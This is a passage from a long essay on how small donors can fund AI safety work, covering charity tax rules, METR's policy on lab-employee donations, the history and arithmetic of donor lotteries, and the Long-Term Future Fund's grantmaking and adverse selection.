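AI company employees may lose more, because most of their wealth is in shares that have risen in value. They can give the shares to a charity or a 501(c)(4) without paying capital gains tax, according to a correction to Transformer's article, but they owe the tax if they sell shares to fund a campaign gift. Anthropic employees may also give up the company's match on shares pledged to charity.

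### When the number of donors matters to a charity

The tax rule that counts any one donor's gift to a public charity only up to 2% of the charity's total support also favours many small donors over a few wealthy ones.

Suppose a private foundation gives a charity $800,000 and 20 people give $10,000 each. The total is $1 million, so at most $20,000 counts from each giver. All the individuals' money counts, but only $20,000 of the foundation's does:

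($200,000 + $20,000) ÷ $1,000,000 = 22%

This is below the third that a public charity normally needs but above the 10% minimum for the looser test. The looser test also depends on factors such as whether the charity keeps raising money from the public and has a broadly representative board. If one person had given the whole $200,000, only $20,000 of it would have counted, and public support would have been 4%, too low even for the looser test.

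The charity needs 37 people giving $10,000 each to reach a third without the foundation giving less. At that point, each additional dollar from small donors lets the foundation give about $2.19 more. This resembles the claim that small gifts unlock larger ones, but the multiple comes from the tax code instead of a guess about the funder's habits.

It rarely works out so well in practice, because the foundation has to want to give more and the charity has to be unwilling to rely on the looser test. The charity measures its support over five years, so one lopsided year may not matter. Money from governments and other public charities normally counts in full, so a large funder can often avoid the problem by giving through a pooled fund, without recruiting small donors.

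### Which money METR refuses

METR tests advanced AI systems and assesses whether their developers might lose control of them. Readers of these assessments need to be able to trust that METR doesn't depend on the developers' money. METR states that it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The policy used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. An ordinary engineer at Anthropic could have given $5,000 then but can't now. METR therefore no longer accepts money from many of the people who are about to become donors because of new AI wealth.

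The words "at the direction of" also complicate the donation swaps described earlier. If an Anthropic employee promises to fund someone's favourite malaria charity in return for a gift to METR, the employee is arguably directing that gift. A less formal arrangement avoids this problem: lab employees can fund organisations that accept their money, and donors without such ties can give more to METR.

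METR's independence still has limits. It uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates, and needs their cooperation to test unreleased systems. Donors could pay for some of the computing, but they can't buy access that a company doesn't want to give. The ban also covers employment rather than financial interest. METR accepts money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although the fortunes of the fund's two main donors may depend heavily on AI companies.

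Small donors without ties to a lab can give METR money without a conflict of interest, but so can many large funders. METR's list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding programme run by TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

METR's size makes it difficult for small gifts to replace these funders. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a machine-written profile and so a weak source, lists a 2025 budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million, with no source providing half or more. If the budget is about right, covering it would take 820 people giving $10,000 each, or 82 giving $100,000. A large independent funder could cover a year with one grant, but METR would then have to worry about depending on that funder instead.

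Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because METR competes with AI companies for staff, so extra donations of any size are useful. But someone who replied to the appeal argued that METR probably wasn't the best choice for individuals. Many grantmakers can fund only or mainly 501(c)(3)s like METR, so individuals who can support 501(c)(4)s may find more neglected work there.

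## Pooling by chance: the donor lottery

Most of the advantages in the earlier cases were larger for medium donors than for small ones. A donor lottery, in which one entrant drawn at random decides where all the entrants' money goes, gives a small donor a chance to become a medium one. Shulman proposed the method in March 2016 in *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* and started the first lottery that December with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

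### From entry to grant

Eighteen people entered, giving between $100 and $5,050 each and $45,650 in total. In *Donor lottery details* (2017), Christiano divided the numbers from zero to about 1.1 trillion among them in proportion to their gifts. Timothy Telleen-Lawton's $5,050 bought the first 11%, from zero to about 122 billion. A US government institute publishes a random number every minute, and everyone had agreed to use the one for noon on 15 January 2017. Its first ten digits, in base 16, came to about 56 billion, so Telleen-Lawton won. None of the entrants could influence the number, and Christiano had published a digital fingerprint of the terms so that nobody could change them unnoticed.

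The money went through Christiano's donor-advised fund, which didn't take gifts under $5,000. People giving less than that donated to a charity Christiano already planned to support. Christiano then gave that charity less and put the difference into the pot, a deliberate use of funging.

Christiano had first promised a pot of $100,000, but cut it to what the entrants had paid so that one of them was sure to win. Later lotteries fixed the pot in advance, which requires a backstop funder. Suppose the pot is $100,000 and the entrants pay in $40,000. The backstop funder holds the other 60% of the numbers. If an entrant wins, the funder adds the missing $60,000. If not, the funder's side keeps the entrants' $40,000 for charity. On average the funder breaks even:

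0.4 × $60,000 = 0.6 × $40,000 = $24,000

This is a real possibility. In January 2019 no entrant won a $100,000 pot, and the organisers kept the money to back later draws.

Winners recommend grants from the pot, but the charity that holds the money makes them. When the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the lottery for its second year, Deere (2017) promised in *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* that the Centre would follow the winner's wishes unless it had a good reason not to. By late 2020 the organisers had never refused a winner's recommendation, though they had told people who asked that they couldn't fund partisan political groups.

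### Fifty hours for the price of half an hour

A donor who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 lottery has a 1% chance of directing the pot, so the expected sum they direct is still $1,000:

0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

What changes is the cost of choosing well. Suppose it takes 50 hours to research the options properly. If the donor values their time at $30 an hour, that is $1,500 of work to direct a $1,000 gift, which makes no sense. In the lottery the donor does the research only after winning, so the expected time is

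0.01 × 50 hours = 0.5 hours

or $15 worth. Shulman (2016), in *Donor lotteries*, describes this as cutting the cost of research by 99%. If the research doubles the good that each dollar does, a $1,000 entry is worth as much as $2,000 given directly.

Doubling is probably too optimistic for a donor who has already chosen AI safety. The organisers of the 2020–21 lottery guessed that picking a better organisation within the same field might add about 25%, and that the large gains came from switching to a better cause. At 25%, the $1,000 entry is worth $1,250, which is still a good return on half an hour.

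A winner also has more options, such as inviting proposals, paying for a new post or helping to start an organisation. Charities and experts will spend longer advising somebody with $100,000.

Shulman argues that entering a donor lottery doesn't change how much money anybody else can expect to direct. This is his answer to entrants, who often worry that somebody else will win and waste the money. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each of them has a 90% chance of losing $10,000 to another person's choice and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money, so the expected loss and the expected gain are both $9,000. The exception is an entrant whose favourite charity does actual harm, since the lottery might help that person fund it more effectively.

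### Choosing a size

Shulman drew a larger conclusion in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. He argued that whatever size of donor does the most good per dollar, a person with $1,000 can use a fair lottery to get a chance of becoming that size. They could try for $100,000 first and, if they won, spend part of their research time deciding whether to gamble it on a 10% chance at $1 million. If the giant funders turned out to be best, they could match a giant's last dollar by paying for something the giant would otherwise have funded, which would free the giant's money for another grant. If this argument is right, a small donor should never expect to do less good per dollar than a large one, however much better large donors are at giving.

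A lottery could therefore bring a small donor into Shulman's preferred range of $100,000 to $100 million. A donor at the bottom of that range can spend longer on each dollar than a large funder does. A donor who spends 50 hours researching where to give $100,000 allocates $2,000 an hour, while a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams allocates about $15,000 an hour. The grantmaker's time is presumably worth more, but perhaps not seven times more.

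The range spans a factor of 1,000 and rests on general reasoning, with no data on how donors of different sizes have done. Shulman's practical advice was narrower, that small donors should use lotteries to reach $50,000 to $500,000, because those who keep gambling for more are likely to miss good small projects. A winner who has found an excellent group that needs $100,000 should fund it, since gambling the money for a 10% chance at $1 million would mean a 90% chance of giving that group nothing.

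The lottery suits people whose gift is small relative to the pot. Ben Kuhn, a larger donor, skipped the 2017 draw because he would have had about a 50% chance of having to decide where the money went himself. The organisers later suggested aiming for a 1% to 30% chance of winning. For a $100,000 pot, that means entries of $1,000 to $30,000, a range that includes what many of the small donors in this debate give.

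### Telleen-Lawton: two grants in three years

Telleen-Lawton had worked at GiveWell and by 2017 was working with the Center for Applied Rationality in the San Francisco Bay Area. He would have spent a couple of hours choosing between organisations he already knew if he had been giving $5,000. Now that he had nearly $46,000 to give, he was no longer satisfied with well-known groups that Open Philanthropy was already funding, and wanted to find projects that would act differently because of his money.

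In October 2017 he helped teach two workshops near Prague that the Czech Association for Effective Altruism had organised. He was impressed by how well the volunteers ran them, and learned that their director, who had worked almost full-time for very little pay, was leaving for a paid job. He decided to fund one full-time post for a year. The grant came to about $25,000. This was some $5,000 more than he had planned, because of the cost of getting the money to the group.

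Telleen-Lawton believed that without the money, the association would have taken at least eight more months to hire anybody. He thought that having paid staff had also helped it win larger grants. The association went on to help organise a summer school and a research programme on AI safety. One of its leaders was Jan Kulveit, whose research group Richard Ngo supported in 2025. Telleen-Lawton based his estimate of eight months partly on conversations with Kulveit, who had an interest in the answer, but it is at least a specific claim about what the money changed.

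He didn't find a second project until late April 2020, when a colleague told him about Epidemic Forecasting, a new group that combined epidemic models with skilled forecasters' judgement to advise governments on Covid-19. The group was deciding how many people to hire, and the usual funders might have taken much longer to commit. He gave it the remaining $23,500 and added some of his own money. By August its research had appeared in a Vox article, and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials. These were early signs of use, and he had expected from the start that the project would probably come to nothing.

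Telleen-Lawton thought his biggest mistake was not telling more people that he had money to give. Neither group knew he was looking until he or a friend found it. The clearest mistake was leaving the money poorly invested. It grew by almost $3,000 over the three years, and he estimated it would have grown by at least $5,000 more in a share index fund.

He also came to think that living and working among effective altruists in the Bay Area had made him much more likely to hear about projects that larger donors hadn't funded. He had found two in three years without advertising, and guessed that he could find one a year or more if he tried. Winning the lottery gave him a reason to look for such projects, but he still depended on personal contacts to find them.

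*2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (Rheingans-Yoo, 2020) describes a winner without those contacts. Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won $500,000 in January 2019 and expected to spend it mainly on protecting the long-run future or on building effective altruism. But other large donors already knew the first field better, and assessing organisations in the second depended on knowing the people in them, which was hard from Hong Kong. The pooled funds' grants were difficult to evaluate for much the same reasons. Rheingans-Yoo instead gave $165,000 to two branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, and then turned to the pandemic. Almost two years after the draw, Rheingans-Yoo still hadn't decided what to do with some of the money.

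That may have been a good use of the money, but it isn't encouraging for an entrant who wants to fund AI safety and knows nobody in the field. Half a million dollars was enough to justify a lot of research, and Rheingans-Yoo mainly learned from it that other people were better placed to choose.

### Gleave: a professional review by an amateur

Adam Gleave, who later made the SaferAI regrant, won the $100,000 pot drawn in January 2018. He seems to have entered about $22,000, which gave him roughly a 22% chance.

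Gleave worked much more like a foundation than Telleen-Lawton did. He reviewed several organisations and, nine months after the draw, published his reasoning in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018). He wrote it for other donors, because several of the groups he chose still had large funding gaps. He explained his philosophical views, how he searched, and how he planned to measure the results.

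He divided the money among four groups. Most of it went to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a catastrophe such as a nuclear war ruins normal farming. *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) progress* (2018) puts its lottery grant at $70,000. The other $30,000 went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, to AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, and to a group working on wild animal suffering. So less than a third of the money could have gone to AI work.

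Gleave had chosen measures for assessing these grants, but nobody seems to have published a later assessment. ALLFED was young and still short of money, so the $70,000 probably let it do more, but that doesn't establish that the grant was a better choice than the alternatives.

The lottery's effect on Gleave is easier to see. By 2020 he was on the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund, and he was later a regrantor at Manifund, though he might well have become a grantmaker anyway. Buonanno, another winner, counts grantmaking experience as a benefit of the lottery, since winners can get it without first persuading a foundation to hire them. Gleave's report also had some influence on other donors. Rheingans-Yoo used it as a model and regretted not matching its standard.

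### Waiting, practice and risk

Delay is the most serious objection to using a donor lottery for AI safety. If a dollar loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay, it loses about half in three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which cancels out the benefit of research that makes each dollar twice as effective. Telleen-Lawton accepted that his delay might have been a significant drawback.

A winner doesn't have to take three years, and can give to a pooled fund once the search stops being worthwhile. But a person who has just won $100,000 feels obliged to do something clever with it, and so has a reason to wait. Waiting would be particularly bad after a draw this winter. Most lotteries have held their draw in late January, and a winner who took six months from then would be giving after many Anthropic employees had become free to sell or donate their shares.

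Entrants also can't promise a charity support in future years. Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this in reply to Shulman, noting that a charity can grow faster if it knows next year's income. Shulman thought this would matter for a limited number of fast-growing groups, and that a well-informed winner could spread a grant over several years.

Another drawback is that most donors get less practice at deciding where to give. If a hundred donors enter a lottery, the winner thinks hard about the decision, but the other 99 may hardly think about it at all, whereas in an ordinary year each would think about it a little. Shulman therefore suggested keeping some money back to give directly. Jacob Steinhardt, who entered the first lottery, put most of that year's donations into it and allocated the rest himself. Christiano suggests keeping back about 10%, and Buonanno about half. One critic doubted that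 this would help much, because people may choose carelessly when they have only a small amount left to give.

In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Kaufman (2022) thinks lotteries do slightly more harm than good, mainly because they are hard to explain. When a friend asks where you gave this year, "I traded $10,000 for a 1% chance of directing $1 million" sounds like gambling and doesn't help the friend decide where to give. Christiano replied that anybody who gives 10% directly can talk about that gift instead. For somebody with Kaufman's public profile, being able to explain a donation could easily matter more than slightly better research, but most small donors don't inspire many other people to give.

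When Kaufman was earning a high salary in order to donate, he had as much to give as a small lottery winner, but extra research didn't change his mind about where to give it. Christiano answered that in the two cases he knew best, winning had led to very different grants. The records of Telleen-Lawton and Rheingans-Yoo support Christiano, though they don't show that the new choices were better.

Some people dislike the most likely outcome, which is that a stranger decides where their money goes. The lottery is a poor fit for a donor who needs to know that this year's gift bought something in particular. The usual reply is that risk matters less in charity than in personal finances. Losing your savings hurts much more than doubling them helps, but in a field with plenty of other donors, it makes little difference whether one person gives $1,000 for certain or has a 1% chance of giving $100,000.

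The reply fails when the recipient is tiny. Take Shulman's example of a group with a $50,000 budget, and assume logarithmic returns as before. A certain gift of $10,000 is compared below with a 10% chance of $100,000:

ln(60/50) ≈ 0.18

0.1 × ln(150/50) ≈ 0.11

The lottery loses about 40% of the gift's value, but only about 0.1% if the money supports a field that spends $50 million a year. So someone who would otherwise be one of a small group's main supporters shouldn't enter, while someone who would give to a large group or a fund can mostly ignore this risk.

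### What a winner can't fund

The organiser's check rules out several of the gifts that gave small donors an advantage in earlier cases, including any to Alex Bores's campaign. Paying an individual is also harder than with one's own money, because the organiser has to be satisfied that the work benefits the public. The rules allowed Beth Barnes, who won $500,000 in the January 2020 draw, to fund a year of Adam Shimi's AI safety research, but the project needed an institution willing to take part. She made a grant of €34,000 to the French effective altruism organisation, which employed him.

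Donors can avoid most of these limits by keeping such gifts out of the lottery. An organiser of the 2020–21 lottery went further, saying that people with an unusual idea that nobody else was likely to fund should fund it themselves instead of entering. That advice fits the evidence from Ngo and the Manifund regrantors. A donor who knows that a colleague needs $5,000 next month has already found somewhere to give, which is what the lottery is supposed to help a winner do. Entering the lottery with that money would give them a 5% chance of directing $100,000 and a 95% chance of giving the colleague nothing.

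### Who has to explain

Winners who publish their reasons let other donors learn from them, but they may choose differently because they expect to have to explain their choices. One critic thought that reports like Gleave's probably did net harm. Institutions already favour established people and grants they can defend in public, while a lottery winner is free to trust private impressions. The critic guessed that grants based on such impressions could do two to ten times as much good.

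Another participant replied that pressure to explain also discourages bad grants. Suppose a grant that can be justified publicly is worth 1, one that is good for private reasons is worth *m*, and one with no good justification is worth nothing. Without any pressure, a fraction *s* of a winner's grants are good for private reasons and the rest are worthless. Freedom from having to explain is then better if

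*s* × *m* > 1

More than half of the private choices have to be good at *m* = 2, but only more than a tenth at *m* = 10. The participant thought ten was far too high for the average winner, because most entrants have no special information. They also thought a well-funded blunder could damage other people's reputations too. The critic answered that the information needn't be secret, because everybody trusts a few people whom funders don't know, and that a typical winner would have at least one or two opportunities to fund such people. Becker's experience with eight regrants suggests that this is roughly right, but that the opportunities may be much smaller than the pot.

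The organisers decided to encourage reports but not require them. In the discussion of the 2017 lottery, one person said they would be less excited to enter if they expected to have to account for their choices, and Deere changed the wording to make clear that winners had no obligation. Winners may also stay anonymous, as the most recent one has. This removes the pressure, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the lottery improves anybody's giving. The winners who published reports may also have been more careful than the others.

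Buonanno had a more basic worry that a random winner might not treat the pot as real money, or that other people would take the winner's views too seriously. A draw doesn't select for skill, and Buonanno learned basic concepts such as "theory of change" only after winning $500,000. But the size of the pot made it worth asking knowledgeable people whether particular funds were reliable. Buonanno might otherwise have given to one popular fund, but concluded that it probably hadn't been reliable. For a winner who intends to defer to professionals, checking whether they are reliable may be the most useful thing to do with the win.

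### Sixteen draws, then none

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, took over the lottery in its later years. Its *Donor Lottery* lists every draw from 2018 onwards. The record below also includes the first lottery.

| Draw | Pots |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 |
| January 2018 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
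| January 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2022 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2024 | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | $200,000 |

The 16 pots since 2018 total $7.42 million, but Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) gives the total winnings as $4.7 million. The difference is presumably the pots that no entrant won. Entrants may have done best in 2022, when two of them won a total of $2.5 million, according to EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*.

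The pots shrank after January 2023 because the backstop funder withdrew. Giving What We Can (2023) said that the withdrawal was not due to any problem with the lottery, and asked for new backers. The size of the pots therefore depended on one large donor, even though the lottery was meant to make small donors more independent.

In the last draw, in January 2025, 21 donors gave $108,577.65 towards a $200,000 pot (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024, *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*). They gave about $5,200 each on average and had a 54% chance that one of them would win. The winner was one of these donors, who remained anonymous. The first lottery had attracted 18 people when the idea was untested and the way to pay was clumsy, and Christiano had expected it to grow. Eight years later, the lottery had a proper website and tax deductions in several countries, but only three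 more donors than the first.

In April 2025 Giving What We Can dropped the lottery, along with nine other projects, to concentrate on its pledge. It offered its code and advice to a successor, and was in early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. That December, Buonanno said that Giving What We Can wasn't running a lottery for 2025, but that people could organise their own. *Announcing the 2025 Effective Altruism Donor Lottery* offers $100 tickets, payable through PayPal's service for friends and family, and a commemorative bust for display at Lighthaven. It reads at least partly as a joke, and there is no sign that a draw took place. No organised lottery seems to have run since January 2025.

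Small donors can still arrange a donor lottery privately. Shulman suggested that a few friends who give similar amounts use a public random number to choose one of them, with odds weighted by what each puts in, and then all give where the winner says. Five people with $20,000 each would create a $100,000 pot without a backstop funder. No organiser would have to approve the winner's choice, but the others would have to keep their word. Christiano spent three or four hours organising the first lottery. A group of friends could do it in less time, and could agree beforehand on a deadline for the winner's decision.

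## Leaving the choice to a fund: the Long-Term Future Fund

The winner of a donor lottery still has to choose where the money goes. A donor who would rather not choose can give to a pooled fund, whose grantmakers divide many people's gifts among projects. For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious fund for donors worried about AI. It mostly made small, early grants, the kind that individuals are supposed to be good at. If its managers found and judged those projects better than individuals could, most small donors should have let them choose.

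The fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its fullest figures are in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers January 2022 to April 2023. In those months the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, or about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at a first reading. These rates imply that, of about 870 applications, the managers rejected roughly 220 at a first reading and another 330 or so after closer study.

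### What the managers could check

One manager took charge of each application, weighed its benefits, risks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their scores. The fund usually made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 to 2.5 for years and had risen to 2.9 by 2023. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same system at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the LTFF's managers still make grants. Separate reviewers there also carry out due diligence after the managers approve a grant.

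Anyone can score a proposal from −5 to +5, but the managers had information that most donors can't get. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, gives disguised examples of promising applications that funds rejected in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023). One academic's application described its line of research as new, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Another applicant had endorsements and used the right terminology, but the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A third had already received a grant and produced nothing, without explaining why.

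Some of the problems were more serious. When Linch asked about one rejected project, another grantmaker said its leader had serious failings in professional competence, in a sensitive field. In other cases Linch looked into rumours and found credible evidence of, for example, plagiarism or faked data, which was enough to refuse the grant. But perhaps the most common reason on the list was that the fund had paid for the applicant's earlier work and thought the results were mediocre.

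A small donor could learn some of this by asking what an earlier grant produced. But a busy scientist is less likely to review a proposal for a stranger with $5,000, and a grantmaker who has heard a complaint in confidence probably won't repeat it. The donor also has little to compare the proposal with, while someone who has read several hundred research plans has a fair idea whether this one is unusually good. And checking takes about as long for a $2,000 gift as for a $100,000 one, the problem donor lotteries are meant to solve.

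The managers often relied on other people too, and in those cases their advantage was mostly knowing whom to ask. Oliver Habryka, who recommended $100,000 for the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, wrote in the same report that he had engaged relatively little with the central ideas of Kosoy's research and hadn't found anyone who could explain them simply. He relied on good references and on Kosoy's comments in other discussions. In the fund's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. Linch asked an academic about it, then had a second researcher check the academic's reasoning, and still felt too dependent on both of them.

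Grantmakers can also check applicants too much. Linch once hesitated over a few minor warning signs in an applicant's history, and another grantmaker funded the project without doing the same checks. Linch later became fairly sure that none of the worries had come true.

### What is left after a fund has chosen

These checks create a problem for donors who choose projects themselves. If a fund likes a project, it usually pays for it, and the project stops looking for money. Better-informed people have therefore turned down an unusually large share of the projects still looking. This is called adverse selection, and Linch thought it fairly likely to apply to any unfunded project a donor had heard about through the usual effective altruist channels.

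Some donors told a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had supported projects because they were confident the LTFF would support those projects too, and they could do so sooner. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Let a large funder's last dollar be worth 1. A hundred projects want money, of which 40 are good and worth 2 per dollar, and 60 are poor and worth 0.2. A fund examines them all, and pays for 80% of the good ones and 15% of the poor ones. A donor with weaker judgement likes 70% of the good projects and 40% of the poor ones. (The numbers are invented, but the fund accepts 41% of applications, close to the LTFF's real rate.)

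| Projects | Good | Poor | Average value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.92 |
| Those the donor likes, if no fund has chosen first | 28 | 24 | 1.17 |
| Those the fund leaves | 8 | 51 | 0.44 |
| Those the fund leaves and the donor likes | 5.6 | 20.4 | 0.59 |

If no fund has chosen first, the donor beats the large funder's last dollar by 17%. After the fund has taken its pick, the same donor, with exactly the same skill, does 41% worse than the large funder. A donor who doesn't know whether the fund has seen a project needs the chance *u* that it hasn't to satisfy

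1.17*u* + 0.59(1 − *u*) > 1

which means being about 71% sure. The example also flatters the donor by assuming that the donor and the fund make independent mistakes. If the donor has only read the same proposal that the fund read, liking it adds little, and the expected value falls towards 0.44.

As with Good Ventures' refusals, the fund's reason for saying no matters a lot. Suppose it can afford only half the projects it likes and picks them at random. Among the projects it doesn't fund, those the donor likes are then worth about 0.98 on average, almost as much as the large funder's last dollar. If the fund tells the donor which projects it liked but couldn't afford, those are worth 1.6 on average, and the donor doesn't need any judgement. Donors had an opportunity of this kind in 2023, when the LTFF was short of money and had put approved grants on hold, though these were the weakest grants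 above its bar. Funders have much more money now, so a refusal is stronger evidence against a project than it was then.

### Is one success worth 99 failures?

Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that small funders should spend much time on adverse selection. He compared early grants to startup investments, where missing the one enormous success is worse than backing 99 failures. He gave two examples, each with 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all of them gains 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding all of them loses 1,000, and careful filtering matters a lot.

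Chen thought that the first example was closer to the truth. Jeff Kaufman had objected to the comparison because a startup investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant to a combative and unconvincing spokesperson could do a lot of damage. Neither had data on how common such grants are. Their disagreement matters less for a gift that pays for somebody's three months of interpretability research, which can hardly do as much harm as a gift that launches a new public campaign.

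Chen also knew from experience that a refusal can be a poor guide to a project's worth. His forecasting site, Manifold, "looked pretty sketchy" when his team first applied for grants, and two well-known programmes turned it down. The LTFF gave the team $200,000 in 2022. Linch, who had recommended the grant, was still broadly glad about it in June 2023 but had become less sure how much good it had done.

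### What to ask before giving

The applicant is the easiest person to ask. A donor can ask which funders have considered the project, what they said, what came of any earlier grants, and whether the donor may contact those funders. Linch noted that other funders often didn't think to ask whether the LTFF had rejected a project, and that applicants didn't always mention it.

A donor who reaches the fund should ask whether anybody there studied the project properly, whether the problem was money, scope or quality, and whether the managers would be worried if somebody else paid for it. They may get only part of an answer. Linch was willing to share conclusions with other funders about an applicant's character or about work that only the LTFF had seen, but not the fact that a proposal had simply fallen below the bar. Nor did Linch want to pass on anything an applicant had said in confidence,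 such as a family tragedy that had stopped a project. The private channel that grantmakers were discussing was for professional funders who knew one another, because including every rich individual wasn't practical.

One commenter objected to any such channel because applicants can't answer criticism they never hear, and a mistaken judgement could follow them from funder to funder. The commenter thought faked data called for a public statement, but that most of Linch's other examples were matters of opinion that each funder should judge independently. That would be fairer to applicants, but it would leave small donors with less information, and they are the least able to repeat the investigation themselves.

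Chen thought it was worth checking with other funders about grants above roughly $50,000. For smaller grants, the delay and interruptions could outweigh the benefit, and Manifund had checked on only about two of its first 20 grants. A person giving $3,000 to a project they found on a public website still has good reason to send one email, since the example above suggests the answer could nearly double or halve the expected value of the gift.

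*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a post advising a new grantmaker, also recommends asking others who might know more, and warns that some applicants will try to mislead people who have money. It adds that funders shouldn't reward people for presenting an opportunity only once it has become urgent. Small donors who pride themselves on deciding quickly are especially exposed to such last-minute requests.

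Adverse selection is the biggest problem for donors who browse public appeals. As Linch acknowledged, it is a much smaller problem for donors who find projects through private contacts, because those projects may never have applied to a fund. The three people Joel Becker encouraged to ask for money are an example.

### How good were the grants?

If the managers' information was useful, their grants should have turned out well. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked the outcomes of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them.

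| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40%, and found it disappointing but possibly right for a fund meant to take risks. By the table's figures, 11 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants that Sempere couldn't judge, 11 of 17 did. Those six received more than a third of the money, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than any of these figures.

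One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere didn't know whether the viewers became researchers or donors, which matters more than the number of views. Grantees who already had experience in what they proposed to do seemed to do significantly better than the others, and a small donor can easily check for that experience.

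Sempere mostly relied on brief web searches, and some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work. Sempere also left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Several commenters thought the fund had changed a lot by 2021, and there seems to be no comparable review of its later grants.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* is more recent but looks mainly at how the fund made decisions. The reviewers thought the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and could use more money. They made it a top-rated fund and gave it half the budget of their own fund for catastrophic risks. They also wanted the managers to record their reasoning better and answer applicants faster. They found no clear reason to prefer either this fund or Longview's Longtermism Fund over the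 other.

These evaluations took about ten researcher-days each on average, including planning and correspondence. The reviewers had little expertise in the field and limited access to information, partly because the LTFF wasn't set up for outside evaluation. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, from Giving What We Can, lists the LTFF among the next funds to re-evaluate because its latest evaluation was still the one from 2023.

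Experts can disagree about a grant even when they know how it turned out. The LTFF paid $40,000 for work that ended up using sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recognisable concepts inside a neural network. Anthropic later published similar research, and Linch considered this line of work one of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft of the fund's report strongly disagreed, saying that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because the LTFF-funded work hadn't given others enough reason to build on it. Linch found this plausible but didn't have the technical expertise to settle it.

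This evidence doesn't compare the fund with small donors, because nobody has followed up 23 ordinary people's gifts in the same way. It supports the claim that the LTFF was a competent funder, but not that it was better than its donors would have been.

A gift to the fund also paid for projects near the cutoff for funding rather than an average grant. *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists disguised examples of applications that the LTFF had narrowly accepted or rejected, and says that extra money will pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. One example is a six-month stipend for an independent AI safety researcher. A small donor deciding whether to defer to the fund should compare their own best idea with a grant like that, rather than with a grant to Robert Miles.

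### Crowds and experts at the theatre

The nearest direct comparison of amateur and professional funders comes from the arts. *Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) compared how the public and a panel of experts judged theatre projects on Kickstarter, a website where anyone can contribute to a project. The study used 120 projects that had sought money over three years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The experts had experience in formal arts grantmaking (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2014).

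Mollick and Nanda chose theatre because they expected the crowd and the experts to have very different tastes, but the two groups agreed to a significant extent. They disagreed far more often over projects that the crowd would fund but the experts might not than over the reverse. The projects that only the crowd supported did as well as those both groups liked. So adding a crowd to the experts gave good projects a second chance without an obvious loss of quality.

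This is encouraging for small donors, but theatre is unusually favourable to them. People who pay for plays also watch them, so they are good judges of what an audience wants, whereas donors to alignment research hardly ever use it. A play also succeeds or fails in public within a few months, and a bad one does little harm to other theatres. With 120 projects, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in quality.

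A Kickstarter crowd is also very different from a donor acting alone. A theatre project needs many contributors, so one person's odd enthusiasm isn't enough to fund it, whereas one donor can pay for a $5,000 AI safety project. The study is better evidence for public platforms where several donors share the cost than for private giving.

### Scores without criteria

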